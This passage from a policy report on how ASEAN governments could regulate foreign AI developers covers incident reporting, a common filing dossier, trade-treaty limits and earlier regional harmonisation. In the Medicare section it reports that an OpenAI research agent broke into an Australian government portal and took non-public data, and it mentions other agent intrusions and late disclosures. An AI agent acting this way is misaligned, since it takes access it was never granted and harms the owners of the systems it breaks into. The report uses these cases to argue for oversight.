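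| Illinois SB 315 | Same as California | Same types as New York, plus an audit report | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yearly independent audit from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Above 10²⁶, with further criteria | Results of risk assessment and risk management | No fixed deadline | None required | 30 million won (about $20,000), after a grace period |

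The American state laws are similar. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the frameworks and transparency reports that New York and California require as identical, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds the same core template in Illinois. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) nevertheless calls the state laws a growing patchwork. Both descriptions are fair, because the required documents match but the deadlines and audits differ. ASEAN members could easily create a similar patchwork if they agreed on a form but each set their own deadlines.

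ASEAN governments should not copy the American threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Developers keep finding ways to train capable models with less computation, so such models can fall below it. DeepSeek's V3, released in December 2024, used about 3% of that amount. A ministry that adopted the threshold might receive documents about American models but none about the Chinese ones that local firms download. Chinese developers assess a chatbot's safety for their own government before offering it to the public in China, but much of that assessment concerns political content and would be of little use to a hospital in Da Nang.

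South Korea has a better trigger for foreign companies, which must appoint a domestic representative once they pass any of several size tests, such as a million daily users in the country. Officials can estimate user numbers without knowing how a company trained its model.

A Southeast Asian regulator could, with little added burden, request a developer's safety framework, its transparency report or system card, its EU training data summary, and the information that EU law requires it to give businesses building on its models. Kashyap suggests using the EU code's documentation template for that last item. From 2028, the regulator could also request whatever Illinois requires developers to publish about their audits.

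Confidential filings, including the full model reports in Brussels and the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, are harder to get. California and New York exempt the summaries from public records requests, though a developer could share any of these filings voluntarily. Companies may also cut trade secrets, security details and anything that touches American national security from the documents they publish, provided they describe the cuts. California may pass incident reports to its own agencies and the federal government. New York may pass them to "other governmental entities", and its law does not specify whether foreign ones count, so a regulator in Manila could reasonably ask for them.

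### The Medicare breach

An Australian case shows the value of prompt incident reports. On 19 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) was researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of the company's public models. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) pieced together the dates from emails and texts tabled in parliament.

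| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 15 September | Staff confirm that the portal has a flaw | 88 |

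The prime minister's office learned of the incident nine days after the email. The damage seems to have been small, since OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). But the government learned of the security hole in its server about a month after OpenAI did, and anyone else who found it in that time could have used it.

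A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August would have brought the warning 26 days earlier. But on the published facts, none of the American deadlines would have applied, even if all three laws had been in force. California and New York require developers to report incidents involving death or bodily injury, catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage), or a model that deceives its own developer in a way that raises the risk of such harm. The reports go to state offices, not to the foreign government concerned. The EU code comes closer, with a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, but those reports go to Brussels. The definition in Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is more useful because it covers significant damage to cybersecurity, though lawyers could argue over whether the Medicare breach was significant.

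A reporting deadline that starts when a company discovers an incident would not have shortened the 54 days before discovery. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI was also slow to notice another agent's intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. A company that searches its records less often has less to report. New York reduces this problem slightly by also starting the deadline when a developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. A stronger rule would require companies to keep records of every agent that can reach the internet and to search those records for break-ins at least monthly.

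Companies can also know about an incident and not disclose it. Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI confirmed a separate incident, in which its agents hijacked a German wiki, only after Reuters published the story. Unnamed employees said they had known about it for weeks.

The Australian government also needed to improve its side of the process. OpenAI wrote to an inbox meant for tips from the public, and the message waited almost 36 hours. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, by the prime minister's department, found both the timing and the method of disclosure inadequate and recommended that the government consider mandatory reporting with deadlines. It also found that the government had not designed its incident procedures for such an event. Each ASEAN member therefore needs an address for these reports that someone monitors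 at all hours, which costs far less than an AI regulator.

OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) and offered to help work out how developers and governments should disclose such incidents. ASEAN governments could ask for the same treatment now, before any of them passes a law.

### A common dossier, item by item

A common dossier is one set of documents, in one format, that several regulators accept. The draft below is for general-purpose models from foreign developers. A developer would have to file it if it has at least a million monthly users in the region or sells its model directly to a bank, hospital or ministry there. A twelve-person software firm in Jakarta that meets neither condition would not have to file.

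| Item | Contents | Does it already exist? | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Three named people, one reachable at any hour, and an address for legal papers | Yes, for New York | Before the first sale; changes within five working days |
| Model description | Version, languages, intended uses, restrictions | Yes | Day of release |
| Safety documents | Framework, system card, and a signed statement on the local version | Yes, except the statement | Day of release; revisions when published |
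| Information for businesses | Known weaknesses, tests behind the claims, conditions for safe use | Largely, for the EU | Day of release; answers to questions within 14 days |
| Local-language results | Scores and method for each language in which the company markets the model | Rarely | Within 90 days of release, and before any high-risk use |
| Changes | What will change, when, and what customers should retest | Partly | 30 days ahead; within 24 hours of an urgent repair |
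| Incidents | What happened, whom it affects, what they should do | Only for grave cases | 24 hours if life is in danger, otherwise 72 hours; fuller report within 15 days |
| Foreign findings | Published audit results, recalls and fines elsewhere | Yes | Five working days |
| Redactions | The kind of information removed, and why | Yes, for California and New York | With each document |

Suppose the Californian company whose model the Jakarta bank's loan tool uses releases a new version on 1 March 2027. It files the first four items that day at one address, and every participating regulator receives a copy. Nobody has to approve them, so the launch goes ahead. The Indonesian results are due by the end of May, but the bank may not use the new version for loan decisions until they arrive. If the company plans to retire the old version on 1 July, it must warn the bank by 1 June.

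The incident-reporting requirement should cover the developer's internal systems as well as its products, and any unauthorised access to a computer in a member state. If the company discovers at noon on a Friday that one of its AI agents has entered a Thai hospital's server, it would have until noon on Monday to tell Thailand's contact office. The report should go first to whoever can fix the vulnerability. Other members could receive a shorter version without technical details that might help an attacker.

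For an open-weight model, the local firm would file instead of the original developer. The Hanoi firm with the credit tool would submit the model's public documentation, identify the exact version it downloaded, and supply its own test results. It should also state what information it lacks, so that the banks know.

ASEAN members would also need people to read the documents that developers file. New York charges large developers a share of the cost of administering its law, and ASEAN members could fund a small shared office in the same way. A modest fee from each developer that files would be easier to collect than contributions from eleven finance ministries.

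### One state, several states, or consent

A single government acting alone could obtain only part of the dossier. The division below is a judgement based on the region's bargaining power and on what companies conceded in earlier disputes.

| Who can obtain it | Requirements |
|---|---|
| One state | Contact point; published documents with a local statement; notice of changes; incident reports that concern its own territory |
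| Several states together | Local-language results from the developer; access for outside testers; advance notice of release; copies of confidential reports written for Brussels |
| Any state, but only with the consent of the developer or its home government | Testing before release; inspection of weights or training; power to stop a release worldwide |

Singapore could probably get some of the evidence in the middle group on its own, because of its expertise and its banks. Other members could get part of the same evidence by requiring their own banks and hospitals to run the tests. But local institutions would then bear the cost instead of a rich developer, and each country would repeat the work, so members have good reason to ask the developer together.

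ASEAN could benefit from access that other governments secure for outside testers. Australia plans to penalise companies that refuse independent checks of their models. If the plan succeeds, developers will have a procedure for admitting foreign testers, and ASEAN could ask to use it.

Developers might consent to even the most demanding requirements. Anthropic consented to the tests in 2024, and a government that had handled confidential reports for two years without leaks would have a better case than one asking for the first time. But a law that made sales conditional on handing over weights would more likely cause developers to withdraw from the market, or else go unenforced for a long time.

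### Paperwork and deterrence

Sceptics can point out that documents do not ensure that a model behaves safely. OpenAI's published safety framework did not prevent its agent from breaking into the Medicare portal. Companies also write these documents about themselves. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the Illinois audits as part of a shift away from relying on developers' own reports. But those audits check whether a company complies with the law, so a company with a weak framework could still pass.

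The sceptics are largely right that the framework and the system card may go unread in a ministry without specialists, but they are wrong about notices that a particular person can act on. An incident report lets a server administrator fix a vulnerability, and a change notice lets a hospital retest its system. A regulator short of staff should first require contact details, change notices and incident reports, and add the longer documents once it can name the official who will use them.

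The other objection is that requirements keep suppliers away. The industry's request for a moratorium in Vietnam shows that companies dislike unclear duties, and small markets are most at risk of losing suppliers. A developer might translate and test for Indonesia's 280 million people but not for Timor-Leste's 1.4 million. Members with small markets should therefore accept the common dossier without adding to it. If test results in a small local language are late, they should restrict only the service's high-risk uses.

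Requiring the documents probably won't deter large developers. California already requires most of them, and the Illinois bill passed by 110 votes to none in the state House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). A company that wants to sell in those states will have written the documents anyway. The local tests do add costs, which fall hardest on smaller developers. Governments could reduce these costs by paying native speakers to write one set of test questions for every supplier to use.

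## Checking the requirements against trade commitments

A common dossier that only foreign developers have to file could break promises that ASEAN members have made in trade agreements, which generally forbid governments to treat foreign suppliers worse than local ones. The remedy is simple: the duty should apply to every developer above the size threshold, including a Vietnamese or Singaporean one that grows large enough. Other requirements need more careful drafting. A ministry can check each of them by asking four questions in order:

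1. Has the country made a commitment that covers the service?
2. Does the rule treat foreign suppliers worse than local ones, or one foreign country's suppliers worse than another's?
3. Does a treaty forbid this kind of rule outright, such as a demand for a local office, for data storage inside the country, or for source code?
4. If the rule fails the second or third question, does an exception allow it anyway?

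The answers depend on which treaties the country has joined.

| Agreement | ASEAN members | Other important parties | Main limits on access conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), part of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | All eleven | United States, China, EU | No quotas or discrimination in the services a member has listed |
| Regional Comprehensive Economic Partnership (RCEP) | All except Timor-Leste | China, Japan, South Korea | Similar rules on services; limits on data localisation, with wide exceptions |
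| Comprehensive and Progressive Agreement for Trans-Pacific Partnership (CPTPP) | Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore, Vietnam | Britain, Canada, Japan | Limits on local presence, data localisation and source-code demands, with narrower exceptions |
| DEFA | All eleven signed, but it is not yet in force | None | Text unpublished at signing |

### Coverage and equal treatment

Under GATS, a government owes market access and equal treatment only in the sectors it has listed. Most of these lists date from the 1990s, so they do not mention chatbots. The closest entry is usually computer services, which include data processing. Vietnam listed computer services when it joined the WTO in 2007 and promised not to limit their supply from abroad. A lawyer might instead classify the Jakarta bank's loan tool as a financial service, a sector in which governments often promised less. CPTPP instead covers every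 service that a member has not expressly excluded. Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore also accepted this approach in RCEP.

A rule can breach equal treatment through its effects even if its wording is neutral. A threshold of a million users will apply mostly to foreign companies. That is not automatically discrimination, but the government should be able to justify the number by pointing to the harm a widely used model can do. A requirement to test models in Khmer may also be harder for a foreign developer to meet than for a firm in Phnom Penh, but GATS does not require governments to compensate for disadvantages that come simply from being foreign.

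Governments must also treat foreign countries alike. If a ministry copied the American computing threshold, and that threshold covered American models but not equally capable Chinese ones, the United States could complain that the rule favoured China.

### Forbidden rules and exceptions

CPTPP bars members from requiring a supplier from another member to open an office, set up a company or live in the country as a condition of selling services across the border. RCEP has a similar rule for the four ASEAN members that accepted the broader method of coverage. Each country can list exceptions, so a ministry also has to read its country's annexes.

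Data localisation measures require companies to keep data, or the computers that process it, inside the country. The OECD's *Maximising the benefits of cross-border data flow regulation* reports that these measures are becoming more common and more restrictive in the region. Both RCEP and CPTPP restrict them. RCEP gave Vietnam five years to comply, until 1 January 2027, and allows Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar up to three years more.

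RCEP's limits are weak, though. Under RCEP, a government may decide for itself which restrictions on data transfers are necessary for its public policy, according to *ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement Substantially Concluded* (2026) by JETRO, Japan's trade promotion agency. RCEP also excludes its electronic commerce chapter from dispute settlement. CPTPP allows exceptions for legitimate public policy too, but a measure must restrict trade no more than its purpose requires, and another member can ask a panel to judge whether it meets that test.

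GATS has general exceptions for measures necessary to protect public morals, public order, health, privacy or safety, or to prevent fraud. A government that relies on them must not discriminate arbitrarily. For example, Antigua and Barbuda challenged American laws on online betting at the WTO. In 2005 the WTO's Appellate Body found that a ban on remote betting amounted to a quota of zero on a service the United States had agreed to open. It accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals, but the United States still lost because it had not shown that it applied the ban equally to American companies taking remote bets on horse races.

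A government that blocked a foreign chatbot for making sexual images of children would have a strong moral case under the same exception. It would lose much of the exception's protection if it left a local chatbot with the same fault online.

### Who could bring a case

Only governments can bring cases under these services and digital trade rules. The United States belongs to the WTO but not to RCEP or CPTPP, so it could not challenge Vietnam under the CPTPP ban on source-code demands. However, it has a trade agreement with Singapore, in force since 2004, that limits local presence requirements there. China could bring cases under RCEP's services rules but not under CPTPP.

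An American company may still benefit through a subsidiary. If its Canadian subsidiary does real business in Canada and sells the service to Vietnam, Canada could bring a CPTPP case on the subsidiary's behalf. The source-code rule is harder to use this way because it protects software owned by a company from another member, and the American parent usually owns the model.

Even a government with a good case may gain little from a WTO dispute. Disputes usually take more than a year, and the winner receives no compensation for past losses. Since December 2019, the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear appeals, so a losing government can stall a ruling by appealing.

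### DEFA and its unpublished text

Negotiators began work on DEFA in September 2023. ASEAN announced "substantial conclusion" in October 2025, after 14 rounds, but officials settled the last issues only at a meeting in Manila on 27–29 May 2026. Economic ministers signed the agreement on 14 November. According to ASEAN (2026), it covers digital trade, data governance and privacy, digital identity, electronic payments, online safety, cybersecurity, competition, AI and the movement of skilled workers.

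The legal text was not public the day after signing, according to 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), although Singapore's trade ministry had expected to release it by then. Official descriptions also differed, with the Philippine state news agency reporting that the trade secretary emphasised data protection and consumer protection, while its Malaysian counterpart reported on electronic payments and data flows. The table therefore relies on summaries and, where those lack detail, on forecasts.

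| Subject | What officials or analysts have said | What only the text can settle |
|---|---|---|
| AI | Cooperation and sharing of good practice | Whether any duty is binding |
| Source code | The agreement protects it | Whether regulators keep access |
| Data flows | Common rules, with national exceptions | Who decides whether an exception is necessary |
| Dispute settlement | Analysts expect governments to use it little | Which chapters it covers |
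| Timetables | Ready members may start first | Which duties a member can postpone |

*ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement* (Cepeda, 2026) reports that Singapore's trade ministry said DEFA would take effect 180 days after signing, which would be 13 May 2027. But a Philippine trade official told BusinessWorld before the signing that her country would have to ratify it. Timor-Leste must also complete further procedures to join, according to Radar Digital's *ASEAN signs DEFA agreement for digital trade and payments* (2026). The 2019 electronic commerce agreement that DEFA replaces took almost three years to come into force. Ministries should prepare for May 2027, though a delay would not be surprising.

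DEFA probably does little to restrict AI safety rules themselves. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada reports in *What ASEAN’s New Digital Architecture Means for Canada* that negotiators had largely finished the AI provisions by October 2025, while data flows and privacy took longer. It infers that members agreed early on subjects that barely touched national regulation. JETRO expected the AI provisions to contain no binding obligations. *The Two-Trillion-Dollar Question* (Rafitrandi and Setiawan, 2026), a commentary from the Indonesian think tank CSIS, calls the agreement as a whole legally binding, so members will have firmer duties on other subjects.

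The provision on source code is the first one to read. JETRO predicted that DEFA would copy RCEP's source-code protection, but RCEP does not ban demands for source code and only lists the subject for future talks. Business and civil society wanted different things from the negotiators. The EU-ASEAN Business Council (2025), which represents European multinationals, proposed draft clauses based on CPTPP and other agreements. The Foundation for Media Alternatives, a Philippine digital rights group, reported civil society's fear that governments would lose the power to audit source code and algorithms.

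Singapore's deputy prime minister, Gan Kim Yong, said that countries ready to allow data transfers in a particular sector could start together, with safeguards for privacy, business confidentiality and national security. Wired-Gov reported in June that DEFA was expected to ban only "unnecessary" data localisation. The ban's effect will depend on who decides what is unnecessary. If each government decides for itself, as in RCEP, DEFA will change little for a ministry that wants loan files to stay in Indonesia.

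DEFA will affect companies from outside ASEAN by changing national rules. They may also gain rights under it, depending on how the text defines a protected company. Trade agreements commonly cover foreign-owned firms that do substantial business in a member state. If DEFA does the same, OpenAI's office in Singapore might qualify when selling to Thailand, but a company selling directly from California would not. Either way, the United States could not bring a case under DEFA. Singapore could, but no ASEAN member is known to have taken an economic dispute to a panel under the procedures in place since 1996.

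### The American trade agreements

The United States has sought digital commitments from ASEAN members one at a time, in exchange for tariff relief. President Donald Trump signed "reciprocal trade" agreements with Malaysia and Cambodia on 26 October 2025, and issued framework statements with Thailand and Vietnam. Indonesia signed its agreement on 19 February 2026.

| Member | Document | Status |
|---|---|---|
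| Malaysia | Signed agreement | Never ratified; minister declared it void in March 2026 |
| Cambodia | Signed agreement | Entry into force unconfirmed |
| Indonesia | Signed agreement | Entry into force unconfirmed |
| Thailand and Vietnam | Framework statements | Final agreements unconfirmed |

Malaysia promised not to discriminate against American digital services or impose digital services taxes that discriminated against American companies. It also promised to allow transfers of business data with appropriate protection, and not to make American companies hand over technology, source code or other proprietary knowledge as a condition of doing business. It would have had to consult Washington before signing a digital trade agreement with another country if the agreement endangered essential American interests. Cambodia accepted similar digital clauses. Indonesia had agreed in a July 2025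 framework to recognise American data protection as adequate, so that companies could send Indonesians' personal data to the United States.

These promises left more room for regulation than critics sometimes suggested. KPMG (2025) reported that Malaysia's trade ministry maintained the agreement did not require the country to abolish its service tax on digital services. A tax or filing duty that applied equally to Malaysian and American companies would have been fairly safe under the clauses on discrimination. The clause on proprietary knowledge was a greater threat to regulators because it could have covered model weights and training records as well as source code.

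On 20 February 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency powers law behind Trump's tariffs did not authorise them. The ruling removed the legal basis for the tariff that Malaysia had made concessions to reduce. Griffith University's *Malaysia and the United States* records that Malaysia had never ratified the resulting trade deal, which met a substantial backlash at home. In March the trade minister, Johari Ghani, declared it null and void, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Johari confirms Malaysia-US trade deal nullified* (2026). However, RANE (2026), a risk consultancy, pointed out that neither government had produced a written notice of termination, so the deal's legal status remained unclear. Ministries in Cambodia and Indonesia should ask their trade negotiators whether their country's agreement is in force before they draft requirements to fit its clauses.

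### Three requirements and how to word them

The same regulatory aim can be lawful or unlawful depending on the wording.

| Requirement | Risky wording | Safer wording |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised representative | "Every foreign provider must open a local subsidiary." | "A provider without a local address must appoint a representative, who may be an independent firm." |
| Safety test results | "Foreign developers must test their models at a laboratory in this country." | "Developers above the threshold must file results from any competent laboratory." |
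| Source code or weights | "No model may go on sale until the ministry has a copy of its source code and weights." | "After a serious incident, an inspector may examine the relevant files under secure conditions." |

In Malaysia or Vietnam, the subsidiary rule would conflict with CPTPP's ban on local presence requirements unless the country had reserved the right to impose it. Vietnam's AI law is safer because it also accepts an authorised representative, such as a law firm in Hanoi. Canada could still argue that compulsory representation amounts to a local presence requirement, and no panel has settled the point. Malaysia could lower the risk by accepting a representative anywhere in ASEAN, but its courts would then find it harder to collect a fine. Malaysia could reduce this problem by requiring a deposit or insurance policy, provided local firms with few assets had to provide one too.

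Test results are the easiest of the three requirements to reconcile with trade commitments. None of the treaties forbids a government to request them, and they reveal no source code. However, a rule could breach a treaty if it accepted only tests run by a laboratory in Jakarta or on computers located there. A developer could instead answer the regulator's secret test questions over the internet. If the questions contain real loan files, the bank can remove names and account numbers before sending them. A ministry that accepts documents written for EU regulators should also let a Chinese or Korean developer show that its own documents are equally good, since accepting only European ones could discriminate between countries.

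Source code requirements are the hardest to reconcile with trade commitments. *Shaping Source Code Provision in DEFA* (Mahusin and Prilliadi, 2025), a policy brief from a Jakarta research institute that advises ASEAN, distinguishes access from disclosure. Access means that an official examines the code under controlled conditions, perhaps at the company's office. Disclosure means sharing the code more widely or publishing it. CPTPP restricts both by forbidding members to require "transfer of, or access to" source code as a condition of import, sale or use. The ban covers mass-market software but not software for critical infrastructure. It might not cover the hospital's own program for a drug pump, but it probably would cover the general-purpose model inside the pump.

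Later agreements treat regulators better, as Mahusin and Prilliadi show:

| Agreement | What it lets regulators do |
|---|---|
| CPTPP, and Indonesia's agreement with Australia | Require changes to code so that it complies with the law, with no express right to see it |
| Singapore's digital agreements with Australia, Britain and South Korea | See code for investigations, enforcement and court cases |
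| EU–Singapore digital trade agreement | See code before sale as well, for conformity assessments |

The CPTPP lets a regulator order a company to correct a fault but does not guarantee the regulator a right to look for it. This is a problem for Vietnam now because Article 28 of its AI law gives inspectors broad powers. Vietnam's best defence under the CPTPP is that inspectors use these powers during an investigation and not as a condition of sale. That defence would weaken if the ministry began inspecting every model just before launch.

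Several members already have powers of this kind in other laws. Indonesia requires suppliers of custom-made public software to provide the source code or deposit it with a third party. A Malaysian magistrate can authorise access for a criminal investigation. Thailand's trade secrets law lets agencies disclose secrets when public health or safety requires it. A government buying a system can also ask for source code in the contract, which most trade agreements do not restrict.

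CPTPP's negotiators did not consider whether its source code rule covers weights. Mahusin and Prilliadi define source code as instructions that programmers write and people can read. Weights do not fit that definition, so CPTPP does not clearly forbid regulators from demanding them. Singapore's agreements with Britain and South Korea also protect algorithms "expressed in that source code", which gives developers a slightly stronger argument for refusing. An AI law should name weights separately and allow access only where inspectors cannot answer their question from test results and company records. This limit would barely hinder officials, who could learn little from the weights themselves.

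Mahusin and Prilliadi wanted DEFA to ban making disclosure a condition of market access but to guarantee regulators access before and after sale. Their proposal is a better model than CPTPP for governments that may need to investigate a death or assess a medical device. If DEFA lacks such a guarantee, members should add one in a protocol before they write inspection powers into national laws.

### Pressure without a lawsuit

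The United States can impose tariffs over a foreign rule that breaches no agreement. Section 301 of its Trade Act of 1974 lets its trade office do so after an investigation finds a foreign practice unreasonable and harmful to American commerce. The Supreme Court's ruling on emergency powers left Section 301 intact.

The Trump administration has explicitly targeted other countries' digital rules. In February 2025 Trump ordered officials to consider tariffs against countries whose digital taxes or regulations burdened American companies. In June he broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax two days later, although no tribunal had found it unlawful. In August he threatened countries that kept digital taxes or rules for large platforms with tariffs and limits on chip exports. In December his trade office named European companies, including Spotify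 and the French AI developer Mistral, that could face restrictions in retaliation for the EU's treatment of American technology firms.

The threats of 2025 concerned taxes and platform rules more than AI safety documents. Still, Johari said that Washington had turned to Section 122 of the Trade Act after the court ruling, so it had not given up on tariffs. Section 122 allows a tariff of up to 15%, which expires after 150 days unless Congress extends it. Section 301 is slower but has no such limit, and it is better suited to a dispute over one country's digital law.

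The United States imported about $137 billion of goods from Vietnam in 2024. An extra tariff of one percentage point on those goods would cost $1.4 billion a year, before any fall in sales. That is 35 times the $40 million of leverage that ASEAN might have over one AI supplier in the earlier example. A Vietnamese trade minister would therefore have reason to oppose even a lawful AI rule if Washington seriously threatened to retaliate.

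| | Legal risk | Political pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Who acts | A government that belongs to the treaty | Any powerful government |
| What it must show | A breach of a commitment | Whatever its own law requires |
| How fast it can act | Usually more than a year | Within days, for a threat |
| Best protection | Careful drafting | Modest demands, allies, early talks |

Lawyers can reduce the legal risk, but they can relieve only some of the pressure from foreign governments. A rule that treats all companies equally is harder to portray as an attack on American ones. Requesting documents that California already requires also helps, though the Trump administration has opposed state AI laws too. A ministry should give trade officials the draft early, so that cabinet can decide which requirements are worth a dispute before a foreign government asks about them.

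### Protection for small states

Trade commitments also protect small countries. Suppose the twelve-person firm in Jakarta wants to sell its loan tool to banks in Malaysia and Vietnam. If each country could demand a subsidiary, a local laboratory and a local server, the firm would probably sell only in Indonesia, while a Californian company could pay for all three. Rafitrandi and Setiawan cite an industry estimate that incompatible digital rules cost businesses in the region $15–20 billion a year. They argue that multinationals can manage these rules, but that small firms face a serious barrier to regional trade.

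Antigua's case shows that such protection is limited against a great power. Antigua won a ruling against the United States, which a state so small could hardly have done by bargaining, but the United States kept its restrictions. In 2007 arbitrators allowed Antigua to withhold up to $21 million a year of intellectual property protection from American companies, far less than it had asked for. Malaysia's agreement with Washington offered even less protection. RANE describes a clause that let the United States end the deal if Malaysia made economic arrangements with another country, such as China, that Washington considered harmful to American interests. Under GATS or CPTPP, Malaysia can at least ask a panel to judge a dispute, and it can refuse a demand to favour American suppliers on the grounds that it owes other countries equal treatment.

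Labour groups are right to object to the secrecy around DEFA. The ITUC-Asia Pacific, a regional trade union federation, warned of "regulatory chill", meaning that governments may delay or weaken worker protections for fear of breaking a trade rule. The Daily Tribune's *DEFA* page recorded further complaints from labour groups the day after the signing. Secrecy makes regulatory chill worse, because officials who cannot read a clause tend to assume it forbids more than it does. Malaysia needs the DEFA text before it finishes drafting the inspection powers in its AI bill.

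## How earlier regional regulation was built and what it achieved

ASEAN members have coordinated rules on foreign products, from face cream to cancer drugs, for more than twenty years. None of these schemes let a regional body decide what could go on sale. The table compares seven ASEAN schemes with two from other regions, where countries with few experts shared them.

| Scheme | What members harmonised | Who decides on market entry | How members joined | Time to adoption |
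|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical device directive | Dossier, risk classes, alerts after sale | National regulator | Ratification or acceptance | One to over six years, for eight members |
| Cosmetics directive | Ingredient lists, labels, product file | The company, after notifying each regulator | All signed in 2003 | Over four years |
| Medicine factory inspections | Inspection standard | National regulator, using another member's inspection | All signed in 2009; inspectorates qualified one by one | Varied by inspectorate |
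| Joint assessment of medicines | Scientific review | National regulator | Volunteers for each product | Two years from project to first review |
| Cross-border fund sales | Standards for funds and managers | Host country's regulator, by a faster procedure | Three members began | Under a year |
| Model contract clauses for data | Contract terms | Nobody; companies choose whether to use them | Ministers approved them in 2021 | None needed |
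| Haze agreement | Fire prevention, monitoring, mutual aid | Not applicable | Ratification | Up to 12 years |
| Caribbean Regulatory System | Scientific review | National governments | Health ministers agreed in 2014 | Three years to first reviews |
| African Medicines Agency | Scientific review, inspections | National regulators | Ratification | 34 of 55 states in under eight years |

### The medical device directive

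The closest precedent for a common AI dossier is the ASEAN Medical Device Directive, a treaty despite its name, which ASEAN's ten members at the time signed on 21 November 2014. The text (ASEAN, 2015) sorts devices into four classes, from A (low risk) to D (high risk). It obliges members to adopt a common dossier, a common procedure for alerts after sale and a common form for makers to declare that their devices comply. Each national regulator still registers the device, licenses the firm that sells it and makes the final decision on its class. A member may refuse a device for reasons of religious or cultural sensitivity even if it meets every requirement.

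The treaty took effect on 1 January 2015, but only among members that had ratified or accepted it, and none had by then. Singapore was the first to do so, in November 2015, followed by Laos a month later and Vietnam in March 2016, according to NUS Centre for International Law's *2014 ASEAN Agreement on Medical Device Directive*. The Philippines became the eighth member to do so in March 2021. Brunei and Thailand had still not ratified it by January 2024.

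These dates are a poor guide to what regulators were doing. Malaysia ratified the treaty in 2020, but its 2012 regulations already used matching risk classes, according to its Medical Device Authority (2025). Officials also drafted instructions for the dossier, ASEAN's *Guidance to Common Submission Dossier Template* (2010), four years before the treaty. Vietnam accepted the treaty early, but the criteria its officials now use to judge the dossiers date from January 2024. A plan for a common AI dossier should therefore cover when officials could start using it, as well as when parliaments could ratify it.

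Changing the treaty's main text requires the written agreement of every member, but a committee of national regulators can approve changes to the annexes, which include the dossier template. An AI dossier would need this easier way to update even more, because its list of tests would go out of date much faster than one for syringes.

### One drug pump, two approvals

Suppose a German company wants to sell a drug infusion pump in Singapore and Vietnam. It first works out the pump's risk class. A wrong dose could kill a patient, so the pump probably belongs in class C, moderate to high risk.

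The company then writes the dossier, which describes the pump, lists the safety principles that apply, and includes test results, clinical evidence, a risk analysis, labels and details of the factory. In *Contents of a Product Registration Submission for General Medical Devices* (2021), Singapore's Health Sciences Authority (HSA) explains what belongs in each part. The ASEAN template borrows from an older international one, so the company has probably already prepared much of the material for other markets.

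In Singapore, a local firm submits the dossier and HSA evaluates it. HSA can shorten its review if a foreign regulator it trusts has already approved the pump. In Vietnam, another local firm submits much the same technical material to the health ministry. Evaluators there follow the criteria in the ministry's *Quyết định số 166/QĐ-BYT* (2024), which call for the company to point out new features, such as artificial intelligence. Vietnam can also require labels in Vietnamese. Singapore's approval does not bind the ministry, which may ask the company more questions or refuse the pump.

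Suppose HSA later finds that a software fault makes the pump give double doses. HSA must restrict or withdraw the pump and immediately tell the other members why. The company must report the fault and any repair to the regulator in each country where it sells the pump. Vietnam, now warned, decides for itself what to do about the pumps in its hospitals.

The common dossier mainly saves the company from writing everything twice. If the dossier takes four months to write and two regulators each take eight months to review it, the company saves up to four months of writing, but the regulators still do sixteen months of work between them. A ministry with too few specialists to evaluate the dossier gains little from having it neatly organised.

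### Cosmetics and checks after sale

For cosmetics, ASEAN ended review before sale. Under its *Cosmetic Directive*, which members began applying on 1 January 2008, a company notifies the regulator, puts its product on sale and keeps a file of technical and safety information ready for inspection. ASEAN's *Needs Analysis For Narrowing Development Gaps In The Cosmetic Sector*, which covers Cambodia, Laos, Myanmar and Vietnam, describes notification as replacing approval and emphasizes checks after sale. The directive let members keep non-compliant products on the market for up to 36 months while they adjusted.

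A company must still notify each country separately and have a responsible person in each one, according to *Cosmetic Compliance in ASEAN* by the compliance firm Oxbio. CosmeticsDesign-Asia's *Decoding cosmetic regulation differences within the ASEAN region* (2019) reported that the directive has no legal force until a country writes it into national law, and that countries differ even on what "notification" means, citing Indonesia as an example.

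Countries can also keep extra paperwork after harmonising their rules. Vietnam required importers to show a certificate that a cosmetic was on sale in its country of origin. It dropped this requirement for products from CPTPP countries in 2020, and from 2021 it accepted the ASEAN notification form instead for products from other ASEAN members. In 2024 European companies were still asking Vietnam to abolish the certificate for everyone, arguing in EuroCham Vietnam's *Whitebook 2024* (2024) that the exemptions had caused no safety problems. The companies had a commercial interest in saying so, but the certificate is weak evidence of safety anyway because a foreign trade association can issue it.

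If a member ignores the cosmetics agreement, the others have little recourse, because the agreement provides only that members settle differences amicably, by consultation or negotiation (ASEAN, 2003).

Notification suits products that rarely do serious harm and that an inspector can buy in a shop and test. It also depends on having inspectors, because without them the regulator has only a list of notified cosmetics. Vietnam's AI law uses a stronger version of this method for medium-risk systems.

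### Accepting another member's inspection

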